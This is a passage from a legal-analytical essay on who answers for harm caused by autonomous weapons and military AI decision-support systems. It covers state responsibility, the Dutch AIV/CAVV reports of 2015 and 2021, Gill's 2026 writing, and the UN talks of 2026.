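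Mako is more doubtful in the Lieber Institute's essay, writing that a weapon's actions are difficult to attribute to a state if the weapon acts unpredictably and without specific human direction. But specific direction matters mainly for private people who act on a state's behalf. A soldier who launches a weapon is part of the state, whether or not the weapon behaves as expected.

### Honest mistakes

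An example from Pacholska shows that breach is the more serious problem. An automated gun system guards a military base. Villagers fleeing an attack at night approach the base, carrying machetes for protection, and ignore the warnings. The system identifies them as a threat. In one version, the commander asks human sentries to check and authorises fire after they wrongly confirm that the group is hostile. In the other, the system fires without separate confirmation.

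Pacholska argues that the first version may involve no breach if the commander took every feasible precaution. On this view, the duty of distinction forbids only intentional attacks on civilians, so an honest and reasonable mistake would not breach it, whether the mistake began with the software or with the sentries. Pacholska cites the official positions of Israel, New Zealand and the United States, a British judgment of 2017, and a 2005 award by the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission. The commission did not hold Eritrea responsible for shelling that destroyed civilian property, because the evidence did not suggest an intention to target civilians or other unlawful conduct.

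Pacholska admits that the support is modest. The commission gave deliberate targeting as only one example of an unlawful act. Other scholars think that the duty of distinction has no mental element, so any attack on civilians breaches it. If they are right, the state would be responsible for the villagers' deaths in both versions. Pacholska's view would leave a responsibility gap even for states, although that gap comes from IHL and existed long before AI.

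Pacholska has no doubt that the state breached its duties of precaution and distinction in the second version, because nobody did everything feasible to verify the target. For autonomous weapons in general, a state can therefore use the defence of honest mistake only if the people who deployed the weapon did enough checking beforehand.

The law on malfunctions is less settled. Pacholska reports that lawyers have traditionally not treated harm from a technical error as a breach, and that a simple mechanical failure usually excuses the state. An overlooked design flaw may be different, because the article 36 review should perhaps have caught it. Pacholska warns against accepting "technical error" too readily as an explanation. UN experts on Yemen were concerned that the Saudi-led coalition's investigators often attributed civilian deaths to such errors, with no apparent change in procedure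 afterwards.

### Treating the weapon as the state's agent

Pacholska thinks it could be unfair to make state responsibility depend on a commander's wrongdoing. A future weapon that changes its own rules might pass its review, operate in conditions like those of its tests, and still fail. The commander could then face disciplinary or even criminal charges. Pacholska therefore suggests that states might treat such weapons as their agents, so that the weapon's conduct would count directly as the state's. No state has used this approach, and Pacholska offers it as a proposal for future law.

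The proposal resembles the idea of the weapon as a subordinate but avoids that idea's main defect. Because only the state would be held responsible, nobody would have to punish the machine or find that it had a guilty mind. Boutin was wary of a similar construction for highly autonomous systems because it could encourage people to think of AI as a moral agent. Pacholska insists that the proposal would not give the weapon any legal or moral status.

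The unfairness to the commander is also smaller than it looks. As Pacholska says elsewhere in the article, attribution does not require proof that the commander was culpable, so a state can accept responsibility without prosecuting anyone. Treating the weapon as an agent would not settle whether there was a breach. If the duty of distinction allows for honest mistakes, a machine that selected the target has no beliefs of its own, so a court would need to decide whose belief counts.

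### What a claim against the state can achieve

A state that is responsible for unlawful conduct must stop it, offer guarantees against repetition where appropriate, and make reparation. Boutin sees this as an advantage over criminal law, because a state can be made to change how it tests and buys weapons. State responsibility does not meet Human Rights Watch's demand for punishment, but Boutin regards state and criminal responsibility as complementary.

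The parents of the children on the school bus could not count on a court either, because their own government would have to take up the matter and there might be no court with jurisdiction. The AIV and CAVV noted that victims may also sue a state for a wrongful act under national law. They would have to find a court with jurisdiction, overcome the state's immunity and enforce any judgment, all of which is very difficult if they live under a different legal system from the defendant. The drafters rightly said that this problem is not limited to autonomous weapons. Mako adds that the evidence may lie in classified software and training data, an obstacle that these weapons make worse.

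Victims sometimes receive money without any finding of responsibility. After an American aircraft struck a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the United States made what it calls condolence payments. Pacholska notes that many people consider the strike an obvious violation of IHL, but that states make such payments for both lawful and unlawful attacks.

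## From 2017 to 2026: a changed Dutch position and Gill's later writing

In 2017, Gill, Jelle van Haaster and Mark Roorda published the chapter *Some Legal and Operational Considerations regarding Remote Warfare*. It is about drones and cyber warfare, which they see as successors to the strategic bombing of the Second World War and the intercontinental missiles of the Cold War. They report general agreement that international law, including IHL, applies to the new techniques. They find it less clear how to interpret and apply that law, and offer first indications on the most important questions.

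Remoteness raises a different problem from autonomy. A pilot who steers an armed drone from another continent still chooses the target and can hold fire, so a court knows who decided on the attack. The chapter is therefore weak evidence of what Gill thought about weapons that select their own targets. It does share the 2015 report's premise that existing law covers new weapons and that the difficulty lies in applying it.

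### The 2021 report and its ban

In June 2020 the Dutch government asked the AIV and CAVV to update their advice before a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. *Autonomous weapon systems: The importance of regulation and investment* was drafted by an eight-member committee that did not include Gill, and the report's list of CAVV members no longer includes him. Three of the drafters (van den Herik, van Ginkel and Lammers) had worked with him on the 2015 text. The report is evidence of how Dutch advice developed without him, and he may or may not have agreed with it.

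The AIV and CAVV described their call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons as the most important difference from 2015. They wanted the government to seek a protocol to the Convention that would expressly prohibit developing and using such weapons. They also wanted the Netherlands to invest in semi-autonomous weapons, under stricter rules, because other countries were doing so and some threats, such as hypersonic missiles, move too fast for a human to react.

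They did not think the law had changed since 2015. In their view, IHL already rules out a weapon without human control, because such a weapon cannot apply the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution by itself. A protocol would put that prohibition in writing.

How far this departs from 2015 depends on what "fully autonomous" means, and the 2021 report is inconsistent about it. The AIV and CAVV kept their old definition of an autonomous weapon. They dropped the vocabulary of humans in and on the loop, which they thought had not helped international talks, and adopted a five-level scale that Noel Sharkey devised and Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini developed:

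- Level I: a human selects the target and starts the attack.
- Level II: the weapon suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
- Level III: the weapon selects targets and a human must approve them.
- Level IV: the weapon selects and attacks while a human supervises and can abort.
- Level V: the weapon selects and attacks according to goals that people set beforehand, with no further human involvement.

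The AIV and CAVV equate level V with full autonomy and call it incompatible with IHL. The Harpy, an Israeli aircraft that searches for enemy radars, appears to be a level V weapon, because its crew sets the type of target, the area and the flight time and then has no further part in the attack. Yet the report lists it as "partially autonomous", a category from an ethics committee of the French defence ministry for weapons that cannot change their own criteria or start using lethal force without human intervention. The Harpy needs human intervention to start using lethal force only if launching it counts as intervention. But people also launch level V weapons, so if launching counts, hardly any weapon would be fully autonomous.

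| System | 2015 report | 2021 report |
|---|---|---|
| Goalkeeper, a ship's gun that its operators can shut down | Human on the loop, so not an autonomous weapon | Fits level IV, semi-autonomous |
| Harpy | Autonomous weapon, under human control through the wider loop | Listed as partially autonomous, but fits level V |
| Weapon that rewrites its own rules unpredictably | Nobody should use it | Fully autonomous, and states should ban it |
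| Software that proposes targets to a human | Outside the definition | Resembles levels II and III |

The policy on weapons that rewrite their own rules changed. The drafters of 2015 already thought that nobody should use such weapons, and their successors wanted a treaty to prohibit it. For the Harpy, the change is mostly in how it is classified. A ban on all level V weapons would outlaw it and reverse the 2015 position, but the AIV and CAVV can hardly have intended that if they classed the Harpy as partially autonomous.

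They did change their minds about how much regulation the permitted weapons need. The 2015 drafters had rejected campaigners' demand for full awareness of the target area. But the 2021 report's possible criteria for regulation include remote monitoring so that operators can intervene, especially where a weapon may use lethal force. Designers should also make a weapon switch itself off if it operates for longer or over a larger area than planned. The Harpy, as the 2015 report describes it, would fail the monitoring criterion because nobody can call off its attack.

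The AIV and CAVV would still allow semi-autonomous weapons to attack combatants where the risk to civilians is minimal, whereas the Red Cross opposes any use of autonomous weapons against people.

### Responsibility along the chain

The 2015 report had placed responsibility mainly on the decision to deploy. In 2021 the AIV and CAVV wrote that control should never rest with one person, and that the more autonomous a weapon is, the earlier in the process people must exercise control, including those who design and buy it. The two bodies expected liability to follow control, because a court can normally hold individuals liable only for something they had some control over.

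The 2021 drafters doubted that prosecutors could prove intent against an operator who has only limited control in the final phase of an attack. Like their predecessors, they turned to dolus eventualis, the knowing acceptance of a substantial risk. They suggested that international criminal law arguably includes it already, whereas the 2015 drafters had conceded that the prevailing view of the Rome Statute excludes it. Article 30 of the Statute had not changed in the meantime, and the 2021 report gives little argument for the more optimistic reading.

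They also raised the possibility of punishing operators for negligence. They acknowledged that international criminal law has not adopted this standard, although Dutch law uses it for offences such as culpable homicide. They considered it "morally indefensible" to convict an operator over a malfunction that nobody could have foreseen.

A commander can be liable for failing to limit how subordinates use an autonomous weapon, and may be negligent if they do not find out how it performs. Activating a weapon without being able to reasonably predict its effects may be reckless. If a commander is not criminally liable, the government can still impose disciplinary or administrative sanctions, because under military law commanders remain responsible for everything that happens on the battlefield.

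A developer who programs a weapon to violate IHL may be liable as an accessory, and recklessness may be enough. But the AIV and CAVV thought such cases hard to prove, because malfunctions often result from a mix of design choices, human error and circumstances, and because developers do their work long before the attack. Both bodies thought civil claims for defective products had better prospects, since such claims do not require intent.

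After considering all these people, they concluded that it is "quite possible that nobody can be held legally liable", because each person may have done their job properly. The 2015 report's reasoning implied the same about criminal liability for rare failures, but its drafters were much more confident that someone could be held legally responsible.

### Making the state pay without fault

Under the ordinary rules, a state is responsible only if it has breached an obligation. The AIV and CAVV proposed considering strict liability for technical defects and design flaws in autonomous weapons. The state would then have to pay for the damage even if it had taken every precaution and broken no rule. Some treaties, for example in space law, already impose such liability for risky but lawful activities. Extending it to autonomous weapons would require a new treaty.

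They thought this was a fair way to allocate the risk and expected it to encourage states to demand better quality from developers. States also have more money than individuals.

In the school bus example, suppose the tests were good, the commander had reliable information that the road was closed to civilians, and a software fault made the weapon mistake the bus for an army truck. No one may have committed a crime, and lawyers could argue over whether the state breached IHL. Under strict liability, the families would be entitled to compensation without anyone having to settle that question.

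The proposal does not cover lawful attacks on military targets. If the weapon correctly hit an army truck in a lawful attack and the explosion killed children in a bus behind it, their families would receive nothing. Families would therefore need to know whether the weapon had malfunctioned, but the state would hold most of the evidence. A treaty could deal with this by requiring the state to prove that the weapon worked as designed.

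Strict liability would close the accountability gap in the sense that some body would answer for the harm, but no individual would be punished.

### Gill's position in March 2026

Gill's latest statement on the subject is *The Evolving Architecture of the International Law of Military Operations*, a Lieber Institute post of 18 March 2026 that he signed with Paul Ducheine, Peter Pijpers and Marten Zwanenburg. The four write that public debate often focuses on "killer robots", while the deeper legal challenge is the use of decision-support systems, targeting algorithms and data analysis in planning and carrying out operations. They say AI raises complex questions about how responsibility is distributed among operators, commanders and developers, and leave those questions to future research. They also want the law to address wider risks to compliance and transparency, beyond the review of individual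 weapons under article 36.

This is a change of emphasis from the 2015 report, which excluded such software from its definition. The post does not withdraw the 2015 argument about deployment, which could still be right for the Harpy. But if the distribution of responsibility is still open in 2026, the 2015 report cannot have settled it for AI in general. The post is a short survey by four people that also covers cyberspace, outer space and hybrid conflict, so it would be unwise to read a detailed theory of Gill's into it.

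The post presents *A Research Agenda for Military Law* (2026), an open-access book the four edited. Gill alone wrote its chapter on the *jus ad bellum*, the law on when states may use force. He and Hans Boddens Hosang wrote *Reconciling legal obligations applicable to military operations* (2026), about the difficulties a fragmented legal system creates for military operations. Gill and his co-editors also wrote a three-page closing chapter with suggestions for research, and the *Introduction to A Research Agenda for Military Law* (2026), which lists AI among the technologies the book covers. None of these chapters is mainly about autonomous weapons.

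Klaudia Klonowska and Jonathan Kwik, not Gill, wrote the chapter on AI, *Artificial intelligence in contemporary conflicts and the future of military law* (2026), and its conclusions are theirs. They examine how armed forces have used AI in the Russia-Ukraine and Israel-Hamas wars, and what this means for IHL and accountability. They recommend research on the review and verification of systems, the role of private actors, human-machine interaction, targeting patterns, and how enemies adapt.

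### Why decision support strains the 2015 argument

A decision-support system analyses data or proposes targets, and a human formally decides. Because that person may be unable to check the system's advice, accountability may be no easier to establish than with the Harpy, even though a particular person approved each strike.

Taylor Kate Woodcock, who defended a thesis on AI and the law of war in March 2026 as part of the DILEMA project, explained the problem in an interview with the University of Amsterdam. Armed forces collect more drone footage and intelligence than people can process, so they use software to find patterns in it. Woodcock gives the example of a program that was very successful at distinguishing dogs from wolves, but was later found to rely on the snow in the background. People usually cannot see how a system reached its answer. An officer who is told that a man is probably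 a fighter may not know whether the software recognised a weapon or something irrelevant.

Under the 2015 report's standard, an officer who approves targets without any other information lacks meaningful human control, but showing that control was missing does not establish who is guilty.

For the Harpy, the drafters could go back to the launch, when a commander knew the weapon, the area and the type of target. With decision support, the corresponding earlier decision may be to adopt the software, perhaps months before anyone had a particular target in mind. The people who adopted it may know its error rate but nothing about the man it later marks as a fighter, while the officer who approves the strike knows about him but may know little about the software.

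In an invented example, tests show that 5% of the people a system marks as fighters are civilians. Fifty officers each approve 20 of its recommendations without being able to check them. If the errors are independent and the rate is the same in the field, the officials who adopted the system can expect about 50 civilians among the 1,000 people attacked. Each officer has a 5% chance of error in any one strike and about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one error in 20. The officials are virtually certain that the system will lead to attacks on civilians but order no particular attack, and the officers who order the attacks are not certain that any of their own targets is a civilian.

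Dolus eventualis might cover an officer who knew the error rate and accepted it, if a court regards 5% as a substantial risk, but the virtual-certainty test probably would not. Prosecuting the officials as accomplices would require a principal who committed a crime, and the officers may not have done so.

Woodcock is also concerned about the standard of lawful conduct. An attack on the wrong target does not necessarily violate IHL if the mistake was reasonable given the information available. A commander cannot foresee a particular error by an opaque system, so such errors may come to count as reasonable. This would be worse than an accountability gap, because the harm would no longer be unlawful and even the state would not be responsible under the ordinary rules.

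Courts need not accept that result. A commander who knows that a system regularly makes errors cannot claim to be surprised that it made one, even if no one could have predicted that particular error. A court could ask whether the commander had set limits on the system's use, arranged independent checks and allowed enough time for them. Woodcock wants commanders to remain able to hesitate, and fears that the speed of AI will prevent this.

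The 2021 report is more useful here than its predecessor. The AIV and CAVV recommended that Dutch policy require explainable AI, and that buyers assess what developers do to reduce automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. An officer who can see why the software recommended a target can check the recommendation, and a prosecutor can ask why the officer ignored an obvious fault. But these remain recommendations. In an interview with Cakmak (2025), Klaudia Klonowska said that developments in military defence do not match the calls for human judgement.

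### The ten-year forecasts

In 2015, the drafters expected that up to October 2025 people would remain in the wider loop and autonomous weapons would be unable to apply IHL by themselves.

The first forecast appears to have been right. *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (The Express Tribune, September 2026) reported that countries were already developing and using weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. A Reuters story carried by ThePrint in March referred to "AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons" in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza. The two descriptions may cover some of the same weapons, since the two Dutch reports classify even the Harpy differently. Neither article describes a weapon that chose its own objectives or decided when to go to war. The argument about deployment can therefore still hold after its ten-year limit, because it depends on people making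 the decision to deploy, not on the date.

The second forecast is harder to assess. In 2021 the AIV and CAVV still thought that fully autonomous weapons could not apply distinction and proportionality, and that algorithms were unlikely to learn to do so. AI has advanced greatly since then, but the spread of autonomous weapons does not prove that they can make legal judgements, because an armed force can deploy a weapon that cannot tell civilians from fighters. The 2015 report allowed deployment only when people were almost certain that no violation would follow, and that condition matters more now that such weapons are in use.

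### The UN talks of 2026

Both a ban and strict liability would need a treaty. The Netherlands chaired the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, whose 128 participating states agreed on 5 September 2026 on a text defining these weapons. According to the Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, some states want new rules to close supposed accountability gaps, while others, including Russia and the United States, consider existing law sufficient. At the review conference in Geneva in November, around 100 countries supported legally binding rules (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, Geo News, 2026), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account from an organisation that favours a treaty, describes how Russia rejected the word "negotiate" in the early hours of 21 November.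 The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" within two years, and left open whether it would be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Because the conference works by consensus, a single state can block the protocol that the AIV and CAVV wanted, although supporters could still negotiate a treaty elsewhere.
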